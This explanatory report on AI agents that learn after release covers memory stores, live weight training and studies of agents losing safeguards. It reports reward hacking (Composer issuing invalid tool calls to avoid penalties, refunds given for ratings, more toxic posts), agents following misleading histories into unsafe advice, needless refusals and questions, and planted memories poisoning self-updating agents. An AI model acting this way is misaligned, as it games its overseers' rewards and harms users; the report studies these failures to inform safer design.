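The limits above assume that the agent will sometimes stop by itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on 12 language models stop when their instructions allow it. The 144 tasks gave incomplete instructions and involved tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. In one task, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent risks letting in the wrong person.

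One version of the instructions didn't mention quitting. Another said that the agent could quit at any time. The strictest told it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. These are some of the results for the strictest version:

| Model | Safety without a quit option | Safety with strict instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
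|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the strict instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents tend strongly to finish what they start unless they are clearly told when to stop.

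The loss of helpfulness would probably be larger in ordinary work. Bonagiri and colleagues used tasks designed to cause failures, so an agent lost little by quitting often. An agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence of a real action, and one that followed the strict instructions literally might refuse to edit a file. Instructions like these are a reasonable addition for risky tools, but they don't replace a limit on what the agent can reach, especially since some models ignored them.

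The evidence has other limits. A language model imitated the tools, so no agent explored a live system. Qwen3-32B did the scoring and was also one of the models tested. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The tests measured whether agents stopped, but not whether they learned from stopping or chose safer experiments afterwards.

### Where the theory does not carry over

The theorems depend on a measure of distance that reflects consequences, and similarity of wording is a poor measure. "Delete records last used *before* 2019" and "delete records last used *after* 2019" differ by one word, but the second would delete the records of the company's current customers. An agent that judged familiarity by wording would consider the second command safe because the mentor had approved the first.

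Language models represent text with far more than ten numbers. At 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 993,000 questions in a million steps, so the agent would ask at almost every step. Far fewer dimensions may capture the important differences between situations, but this would need to be checked. However, the formula describes an agent that starts with no knowledge. A language model has already learned that deleting a backup is dangerous, so it may need much less help than the bound suggests.

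Unlike the mentor in the theorem, real mentors also change their minds, and those with approval fatigue may approve requests without reading them. An agent that treats each approval as expert advice would store these careless approvals as examples of what is safe. The theorem's mentor shows the agent what to do, which takes more thought than clicking "yes", so it is closer to a colleague who writes a command than to a user who approves one.

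A designer can still have an agent ask in unfamiliar states by choosing a few features that reflect an action's effects. For a database agent, these might be the table, the number of records that would change, whether someone can restore them, and which programs have read them in the past year. A program should read these values directly from the database. The command about current customers would then look unfamiliar because it affects records that programs read every day, and the agent would ask before running it.

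## Choosing how a released system may learn

An agent that asks the administrator about an unfamiliar command has to store her answer, or it will need to ask again. It can keep the answer in its context, in a memory store or in its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these options in-context, storage-based and parameter-based learning. The choice determines how long the answer lasts, who else it affects and how hard it is to remove.

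*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents build on earlier work, describes learning that outlasts a session with one formula:

(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for whatever the agent keeps outside the weights between sessions, *e* for new experience, and *U* for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In an agent with fixed weights, only *s* can change. Learning in context changes neither θ nor *s*.

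Suppose an agent lists a company's inactive customers by picking everyone who hasn't logged in for seven years. Some of them still pay every month, so the administrator tells the agent to use the last payment instead. Another company uses the same agent for a free service, where logins are the only sign that a customer is active.

### In the context

The administrator's correction becomes part of the text the model reads before each later step. The model's weights stay the same, but the added text changes its output, so the agent makes a new list based on payments. Examples work the same way, and a few correctly labelled customers might convey the rule without anyone stating it.

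The next morning, in a new session, the agent will go by logins again. The correction can also disappear within a session, because the software around the model often replaces older text with a summary when the session becomes too long for the context. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study in which summarising lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some limits on the agent's behaviour.

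### In a memory store

Tablan and colleagues built a memory system, Spark, that several agents can share. In their experiments it works as follows:

1. The session ends, and the agent learns whether it succeeded. After a failure, it may also receive the correct solution. Notes that it tried to save earlier don't take effect, so a confident mistake doesn't become a lasting one.
2. The agent writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It adds the question that a future agent would probably ask when it needs the rule. If it knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but may not guess at the right answer.
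3. Programs reject malicious or worthless notes and merge duplicates.
4. In a later session, the agent searches the store. The system ranks the notes by how relevant they are and how useful they have proved.
5. The notes it finds enter the context and influence the model like any other text.

In the example, the note might read "When listing inactive customers, use the date of the last payment." The note has no effect if the agent doesn't search, or if the search doesn't return it.

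The team tested Spark on 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank, with four attempts at each. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents. With the model Mistral Large, an agent that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded had an average success rate 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. An agent that received the correct actions after a failure reached 2.6 times that rate and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

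These gains come from repeating the same tasks, but the administrator's correction has to help with a different list next month. The feedback was also always right. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes Spark.

A memory store can outlast the model that wrote it. When Mistral and Claude read each other's notes, Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Claude's by 6.6. However, Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did without notes.

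*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary work. It has 120 jobs, each with five different but related assignments, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs. Giving agents feedback after a failure and one chance to revise added a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain includes the benefit of a second try, so it doesn't show how much the agents carried over into later assignments.

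An agent can also store a **skill**, a reusable procedure that it loads when a task needs it. For example, the company could store the whole method for preparing the list, including the database query. This saves work, but Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may reuse a skill learned from one success in a situation where the skill no longer fits.

### In the weights

Training makes small changes to many of the model's numbers. If it works, the model becomes more likely to use payment dates when it gets a similar request, without looking anything up.

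**Test-time training** adjusts the model to the material it has been given before it answers. A program might hide words in a company's database manual, have the model predict them, and change the model's weights to reduce its errors. This doesn't require anyone to correct the model, and the change lasts only if the system keeps the new weights.

**Periodic fine-tuning** collects cases from use and trains the system on them at intervals. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) explains how Trajectory, a start-up, does this with open models adapted to each client. For Decagon, which makes customer service assistants, Trajectory studies conversations that the AI had to pass to a person and uses them to reduce similar failures. The administrator's correction would become a training example that pairs her request with the right list.

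Training a model on new cases can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called **catastrophic forgetting**. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch maintenance data, covering 25 product configurations, to test methods designed to prevent this. These methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The models predicted maintenance needs from sensor data, so the result is only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

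**Online reinforcement learning** uses people's reactions as the reward. Cursor does this with Tab, the part of its programming tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

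0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The model therefore helped about as often as before, and most of the improvement came from learning when not to make a suggestion.

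Training Tab requires reactions to the current model, because reactions to an older version show how to improve that version instead. Cursor therefore released each new version and collected the data for the next in 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. In comparisons on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest and the company measured them itself, but they come from people using the agent for real work.

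*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) offers "continual learning as a service", which hides the training behind an ordinary chat interface. The system stores each live interaction with a score, trains on random samples from this store, and loads the result into the running model. Training changes only a **LoRA adapter**, a small set of extra weights added to the original weights, which stay fixed.

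In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to make it break them. Qwen3-8B succeeded 27.2% of the time without learning, 24.1% with earlier examples in its context, and 75.2% after the best of three training methods. The last figure includes scenarios it had trained on; on those it hadn't yet trained on, it scored 61.2%, compared with 28.3% with examples in context. This is a large gain, but it comes from a prototype tested on 100 scenarios of a single task, where a program could check every answer.

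### The same correction in each place

| | Context | Memory store | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the correction | The text of the session | A note in a file or database | Small changes to many numbers |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends or a summary omits it | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | Until later training overwrites it or someone restores an older version |
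| Whom it affects | The administrator, in this session | Everyone whose agent reads the store | Everyone who uses those weights |
| How to remove it | Start a new session | Delete the note and anything derived from it | Restore a checkpoint from before the training, or retrain without the example |

Ding and colleagues point out that the content of a deleted note can survive in material derived from it, such as a summary. They also list what a designer should know about each stored item: where it came from, who may use it, what allows it to influence an action, whether it can change, whether someone can reverse its effects, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. Saving this information with each note will make later corrections much easier.

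Restoring a checkpoint removes the correction and everything else the model has learned since it was saved. Using a separate adapter for each company limits this loss, because the developer can remove one adapter without affecting other companies.

Training shared weights on a single correction may also have no visible effect. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from Composer's users so noisy that training needed large batches to make progress. An administrator who wants her rule to apply tomorrow would therefore do better with a note than with training.

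### What is in use at the end of 2026

Many people use memory features through chatbots. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation, usually when a user asked it to remember something, and the notes often became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which draws memories from past chats, and it released a more capable version in June 2026. The Decoder reports that users can correct an entry or choose "Don't mention this again", and can switch off saved memories and chat history separately. But they can't see everything the system remembers, according to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* in Tom's Guide. Telling the system not to mention something may also leave the information stored.

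Agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex now include skills and memory. *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark, sorts learning systems into five tiers by how much of their own learning they control. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and how it updates. In the next tier, the agent makes these decisions itself within a familiar type of task. *Continual Learning Exam* places current products in the lowest tier, with some signs of the next.

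Some companies already sell products that rely on changing weights after release, though Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as a subject of research. Cursor trains on live feedback, and Trajectory's clients now include the legal software company Harvey, as UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* reports. Trajectory is also opening its training platform to the public.

The form of continual learning as a service that Fallah and colleagues tested is still experimental, as are self-adapting models that would choose their own training material or redesign how they learn. Trajectory's co-founder Michael Elabd argues that keeping people involved in training is safer than fully autonomous self-improvement, though his company sells the kind of training he recommends.

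### Limits on what the system may learn

A designer can set a bound on how far the system may move from the version that passed its tests. For example, a memory store might hold at most 200 notes. A limit on each update isn't enough, because small changes accumulate. If one update can make an agent at most 1.2 times as likely to skip a question, ten updates can make it about six times as likely. The system should therefore also compare itself with the released version. But a bounded system eventually has to discard old lessons or stop learning, which is a problem in work that keeps changing, like Bosch's.

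Readable updates are easier to control. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on agents that keep learning, points out that if an agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can check what it kept as well as what it saw. The developer can also delete the text if the agent's behaviour changes too much. Nobody can read a lesson directly from the weights, which also hold the model's safety training, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. The argument for storing lessons in weights is that some abilities are hard to express as rules, and Fallah and colleagues' result supports this for one task. Another drawback of text is that an agent can copy notes more easily than weights.

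Sharing lessons among all users spreads a useful correction quickly but also spreads mistakes and private information. The rule about payments is right for the administrator's company but wrong for the one with the free service. A reasonable division is to share facts about the software, such as a file size at which an export fails, and keep each company's definitions and preferences separate.

Learning immediately spares users from repeating themselves, while learning in batches gives developers time to average out noisy feedback and test the result. Old data can also make training unstable. This happened with one of Fallah and colleagues' training methods when the system kept each interaction for 50 updates, although keeping interactions for up to 25 updates improved results.

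If 300 agents each write one note a day about what they have learned, and each note takes 30 seconds to read carefully, reviewing them all takes two and a half hours a day, and approval fatigue may set in. It seems better to require review only for notes that would remove a check or widen what an agent may do. A note such as "the administrator always approves" would need review, while a note about a preferred date format can take effect automatically.

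Designers should also monitor learning that makes an agent more cautious. Composer's reward did not penalize it for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor's staff had not noticed the change and corrected the reward. A designer who trains on users' reactions should track how often the agent asks questions, because a rise in questions can look like good judgment.

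### Learning outside the deployed copy

A deployed system doesn't have to learn. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that developers can pool the experience of many deployed systems and train on it centrally. He expected this to work better than having each system learn from its own experience.

In this arrangement, the deployed copies keep fixed weights and start each session without memories, but they record corrections and failures. Developers choose which of these to use, remove private data, train a separate copy, test it and release it as a new version. The developers have therefore tested every copy in use, and they can reinstall the previous version if a new one causes trouble.

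The disadvantage is delay. If the next release is three months away, an administrator who asks for the list every week has to repeat her correction about 13 times. Her rule also shouldn't go into a general model, because it would be wrong for other companies. She can avoid both problems by writing the rule in an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session but can't change.

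Cursor also trains and tests a new version before releasing it, so its method differs from Drexler's mainly in speed. A five-hour cycle gives users improvements sooner but leaves people little time to examine what the new version has learned.

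## How learning from ordinary use weakens safeguards

An update can make an agent better at its job but less likely to refuse a dangerous request. If the developer's tests measure only job performance, the update looks like an improvement. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended change **misevolution**. It can happen without an attacker or harmful training data.

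### Four parts of an agent that can change

Shao and colleagues, who published the study at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested agents that changed their weights, their memory, their tools or their **workflow**, the arrangement of steps and model calls that an agent uses for a task. For three of these, they measured how safely the agents responded to harmful requests:

| What changed | What the test counted | Before learning | After learning | After a remedy |
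|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The weights row comes from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems, solves them and trains on the results. The team ran it on two small models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The models' safety declined gradually, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss. Another system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had failed. After this practice, it no longer avoided phishing websites or refused harmful instructions.

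In the memory test, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing software bugs and wrote down the strategies that worked. Its weights never changed. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. Instructing the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently restored 12.5 of the 45 points.

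In the workflow test, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow that scored best on programming exercises. The winning workflow, which looks harmless, generated three answers and combined them into one. When someone requested malicious software, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, for example choosing a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a fake message. Instructing that step to consider safety helped a little. The agent had already complied with most harmful requests before AFlow changed anything, so it is a poor example of a well-guarded system losing its safeguards.

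The tool test had 25 cases. In one, an agent wrote a tool to unpack an archive for a harmless task, then had the chance to reuse it on an archive whose file names might be crafted to reach outside the chosen folder. The second task ended unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models. The paper's introduction gives the rate as "over 76%", but that is the rate for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. The average alone doesn't show how much harm comes from reuse, because an agent that writes new code every time can make the same mistake. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool before storing it and having a second model check it before reuse, but they didn't test this.

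### When every memory comes from a harmless task

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same memory effect in web browsing and simulated housework. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to coding, where ordinary skill is close to the skill of writing malicious programs. Their agents collected memories only from harmless tasks and kept the same weights throughout. At each step, the agents retrieved the three most relevant memories. The team then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

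With a memory store fixed in advance, compliance rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. With a store that kept growing during use, compliance rose sharply in the early steps of the housework test and never returned to its starting level. In longer runs of about 800 steps, safety continued to get worse.

Long inputs can by themselves make language models less reliable, so the team also ran a control. They removed the memories and lengthened the general instructions until the input was as long as before. These are the rates of compliance with harmful requests on BrowserART, a set of browser tasks:

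| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the content of the memories is responsible. Retrieving more memories at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

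Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In many, the memory supplied a generic procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside. In others, it described an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame. They conclude that agents learn from the memories how to proceed but learn little about when to stop.

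A minority of the changes are less worrying, because the agent had been failing at the harmful task and the memory mainly helped it to produce output in the right format. These cases made up 38.9% of the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the housework test, so the increase there overstates how much more willing the model became.

### Why memories of success favour carrying on

An agent has few reasons to refuse harmless tasks, so refusals rarely enter its memory. A refusal also leaves little to store, because it produces no procedure to reuse on the next task.

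Suppose a database agent has 60 notes about deletions it completed and one about a deletion it stopped because another program needed the records. If it retrieved three notes at random, it would get the warning only about 5% of the time. A real search picks notes by their similarity to the request, but most deletion requests resemble the 60 successes more than the one exception.

Choosing updates by task performance also weakens safeguards. Suppose one workflow checks who uses the records before deleting them and finishes 90 of 100 test tasks in time, while another skips the check and finishes 94. If none of the test tasks involves records that somebody needs, an automatic search will pick the second workflow, because in these tests the check only causes delays.

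One remedy is to store refusals too. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what the agents remembered about them. When the agents stored only examples of carrying out harmful tasks, compliance kept rising. Storing refusals largely prevented the rise, even alongside examples of compliance. But GPT-4o then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse them. Recording the reason for stopping, such as "the accounting program still reads these records", might cause fewer needless refusals than recording only "refused to delete records", but the study didn't compare the two.

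### When feedback rewards the wrong thing

A memory store can also preserve mistakes that pleased users. Suppose a customer service agent gives refunds and records that they lead to high ratings. It may then offer refunds to customers who never asked for one. This is **reward hacking**, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

Safeguards can weaken without any training. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described "in-context reward hacking", in which a language model improves its results by reading feedback on its earlier outputs. In one of their examples, an agent that rewrote posts to attract more engagement also made them more toxic.

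Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one, a medical agent whose reassurances had earned good ratings told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with better past ratings over the right one in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. The researchers deliberately made the histories misleading, so the study doesn't measure how often ordinary use would produce them.

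They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see whether the problem would develop by itself. The agent behaved steadily until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The simulation used only one model and ten test questions at each check, so the timing may be chance, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent less safe.

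In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The misleading histories raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 0% to 100% in customer service, from 40% to 100% in sales and from 0% to 50% in medicine, with no change in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four areas. The other nine models got worse in every area. The two teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication, and each percentage seems to be based on only about ten cases. But Claude's result shows that an agent can read a misleading history without following it.

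Reminders to judge independently had mixed effects. In the earlier study, they lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the later one, they cut GPT-5.2's rate from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service, and two other models became less safe in sales. A company could more reliably prevent the refund mistake with a fixed rule that caps refunds or requires approval for them, because what the agent learns can't change a limit that a separate program enforces.

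### Live training that rewards evasion

Cursor's programming agent, Composer, learned to exploit gaps in its reward while training on real users' reactions. Cursor originally left out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

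Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits because of a similar gap. Suppose an accepted edit scores 1, a rejected edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, an edit scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so asking scores higher whenever *p* is below 50%, even if the request is clear. If an unnecessary question scores −0.2 instead, asking scores higher only when *p* is below 40%. Cursor doesn't give the formula for its corrected reward. Because Composer was asking to avoid a penalty, its questions would not have been concentrated on the actions that most needed approval.

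Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes reward hacking easier to catch, because real users complain when an agent stops being useful, while a simulated test records only a higher score. This seems right for broken tool calls and needless questions. The argument is weaker when the mistake pleases the person giving feedback, as an undeserved refund does. Liu and colleagues found that self-training on answers preferred by simulated users with biased views made models less honest, and those users would have had no reason to complain.

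### Forgetting old skills

Catastrophic forgetting can affect more than an agent's weights. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied it in workflows, stored skills, weights and memory. They define forgetting as an increase in an agent's average loss on old tasks after it adapts to new ones.

Their remedy adds a penalty for disturbing what earlier tasks relied on. The agent looks for a new state *R* that minimises

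(loss on new tasks) + λ · Ω(*R*, *R*ₒₗₔ)

where Ω measures the disturbance compared with the old state and λ sets how much it counts. For weights, Ω is half the sum of *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,ₒₗₔ)², where *F*ᵢ estimates how important weight *i* was for the old tasks. If two weights each move by 0.1, one with importance 10 and one with importance 0.1, they add 0.05 and 0.0005 to the penalty. The system can therefore change the unimportant weight almost freely.

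In the workflow test, agents started with a workflow that suited simple customer service tasks and adapted it to harder ones. Afterwards, agents using the penalty completed 52.8% of the simple tasks and 33.4% of the harder ones, compared with 41.8% and 23.9% for agents using the ordinary method. The gap on simple tasks does not measure how much the agents forgot, because both figures were taken after learning. The ordinary method had kept adding checks to the workflow, some of which rejected valid actions or ended tasks that could still have succeeded.

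The gains were smaller for weights, where the penalty raised final scores by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points, and for memory, where it reduced the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

A test of stored skills by Yu and colleagues suggests how a safeguard could disappear, although it didn't measure safety. The ordinary method deleted the least-used skill whenever the store was full. An agent that discards notes this way would probably delete a rule about records needed for the yearly audit before the audit took place, because the rule might go unused for 11 months. Designers can exempt such rules from automatic deletion, or keep them in an instruction file that the agent can't change.

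### Memories that somebody planted

An outsider can also put misleading text where an agent will read it. If the agent keeps nothing between sessions, the effect usually ends with the session. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a learning agent may copy the text into its memory, build it into a tool or train on it. The influence then continues after the attacker has gone. In their tests of Hermes, an open-source agent that updates itself, a security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks on the update process.

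Code from the internet carries the same risk. Shao and colleagues gave agents popular software projects containing hidden malicious code and asked them to turn each one into a tool. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. Even when the instructions told the agents to assess a project's safety first, that model refused only 69.0% of the time.

Such a reminder helps some newer models much more than others. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it cut the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro accepted malicious projects from 95.0% to 2.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 86.2% to 3.1%. The rate for ByteDance's Doubao model fell only from 88.4% to 83.0%. The reminder adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out, but a designer has to test it on the model the company uses.

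Reading what strangers write doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own core instructions during that time. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried to mislead the models with planted text. The attacks succeeded less often on all four. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%, while for two others it fell by only one attack in 30. This is probably because the agents picked up some caution from Moltbook, where about a third of the most popular posts discussed safety.

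### How far this applies to commercial products

None of these experiments measured a commercial memory feature before and after months of real use. The researchers ran commercial models in research software that controlled what to store and when to retrieve it. ChatGPT's memory may select different information. Cursor's account of Composer does not cover whether training changed how often the model refuses harmful requests.

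Products also have safeguards that these tests mostly left out. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so a misleading memory has less chance to influence it. An agent that becomes more willing to delete records may still be unable to delete them without approval.

The benchmarks also consist of harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary use. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a rise in compliance from 17% to 22% adds one harmful action per 200,000 requests. That would still matter for an agent with millions of users, or for one whose mistakes are irreversible. The refund problem could be much more common, because it arises from ordinary customer requests.

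Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may resist misleading memories better. But a model that passes one of these tests can fail another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected by the misleading histories, yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests, memories of harmless tasks made it more compliant on all three benchmarks.

### Learning that strengthens a safeguard

A system can also become safer through experience after release if it learns where its safeguards went wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses an agent's actions. The guardrail's weights stay fixed, and it learns by storing rules drawn from users' reports of its mistakes.

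Some of these rules are broad, such as one that allows sharing information that is already public. LiSA adds narrower rules where similar cases have different right answers. For example, coworkers may share details for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance information without a need to know it.

LiSA doesn't use a broad rule until enough evidence supports it. If a rule has been right *s* times and wrong *c* times, its confidence is a low quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*), which describes how accurate the rule could plausibly be. With the quantile set at 5% (chosen here for illustration), a rule that has been right once and never wrong has a confidence of 0.22, and one that has been right ten times and never wrong has 0.76, although both have a success rate of 100%.

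Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three benchmarks of privacy and harmful actions. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed dangers and false alarms:

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the confidence requirement | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

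ReasoningBank made agents less safe when Zhao and colleagues filled it with memories of completed tasks. Here the same memory method made a guardrail more accurate, because its memories came from corrected safety decisions. The confidence requirement made little difference when every report was correct, but it preserved most of the improvement when a fifth of the reports were wrong.

The simulation was easier than real use in one respect, because the guardrail received a report on every mistake. Kim and colleagues flipped some of the reports at random, but real reporting errors are likely to be skewed in one direction, since people notice when a guardrail blocks their work but may never learn that it allowed something dangerous. If users report half of the wrongly blocked actions and a twentieth of the wrongly allowed ones, and the two mistakes are equally common, the guardrail receives ten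 reports that favour loosening its rules for every one that favours tightening them. LiSA lets a designer require more evidence for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them. This would slow the loosening, but somebody would still have to look for unreported dangerous actions.

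## Learning abilities that nobody planned

Designers deliberately add memory stores and training cycles. But training can also produce a system that learns by a method nobody wrote, and agents can pass information to later sessions through places nobody intended as memory. A company's agent might therefore succeed in December at tasks it failed when tested in June, even if its weights haven't changed and its memory store is empty.

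### Networks that learn with fixed weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on bandit problems. In each problem, the network chose 100 times between two options that paid out with unknown probabilities. At every step, it received its last choice and the resulting reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights over 20,000 problems to increase the total reward.

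Always preferring the same option does not work well here, because the better option changes from one problem to the next. The weights that score best make the network try both options and then more often choose the one that has given more reward. The network stores the results in its **activations**, temporary values carried from one step to the next, so it can keep learning after training ends. The team froze the weights and tested the network on new problems. Its best versions beat two standard bandit algorithms, but not the theoretically optimal method. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance.

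The learned method can include giving up immediate reward for information. In another test, the network chose five times among eleven options. One option gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which option gave 5. The network learned to take the informative option once and the best option four times, for an average total of 20.55. Ignoring the informative option and trying the others one by one until it found the best one would give an average total of 11.

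The clearest learning curve comes from a task that Harry Harlow gave to monkeys in 1949. In Wang and colleagues' version, the network looked at a simulated screen and could turn its view left or right. On each trial it had to look at a cross in the middle, and then two pictures appeared. It chose one by turning towards it. One picture earned 1 and the other lost 1. The same pair came back for up to ten trials, with the sides shuffled, and then the team replaced both pictures. For the test, they froze the weights and used pictures that had never appeared in training. A successful network's curve looked like this:

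| Trial with the same pair | How often it chose the rewarded picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | about half the time, since it has to guess |
| 2 to 10 | every time |

One result is enough to identify the right picture, because if the chosen one loses, the other must be right. Over ten trials the network can earn an average of 9 from the pictures, because the first guess earns 0 on average and each of the nine later choices earns 1.

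Even with the best design and settings, only 43% of training runs reached the top score. So two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce one system with this ability and one without it.

### Language models that improve over repeated attempts

A language model can use the text in its context as its memory. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hundred puzzles that each required combining four numbers to make 24. Each new prompt contained the model's earlier attempts, with a numerical score for every step. The instructions alternated between trying something different and building on its best attempts. GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, so it never learned for certain whether an answer was right.

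Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. Performance dropped when the context held only the last three attempts or left out the scores. Song and colleagues conclude that the model does reinforcement learning in its context.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues dispute this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026). They had a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, repeat programming and science tasks. In some runs they reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts looked best, and in others they used random scores or none. The model improved almost as much as it did with true scores. They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems. In only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem did the model improve because the scores were true. In another 133 it improved regardless of the scores,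 and in 213 it didn't improve.

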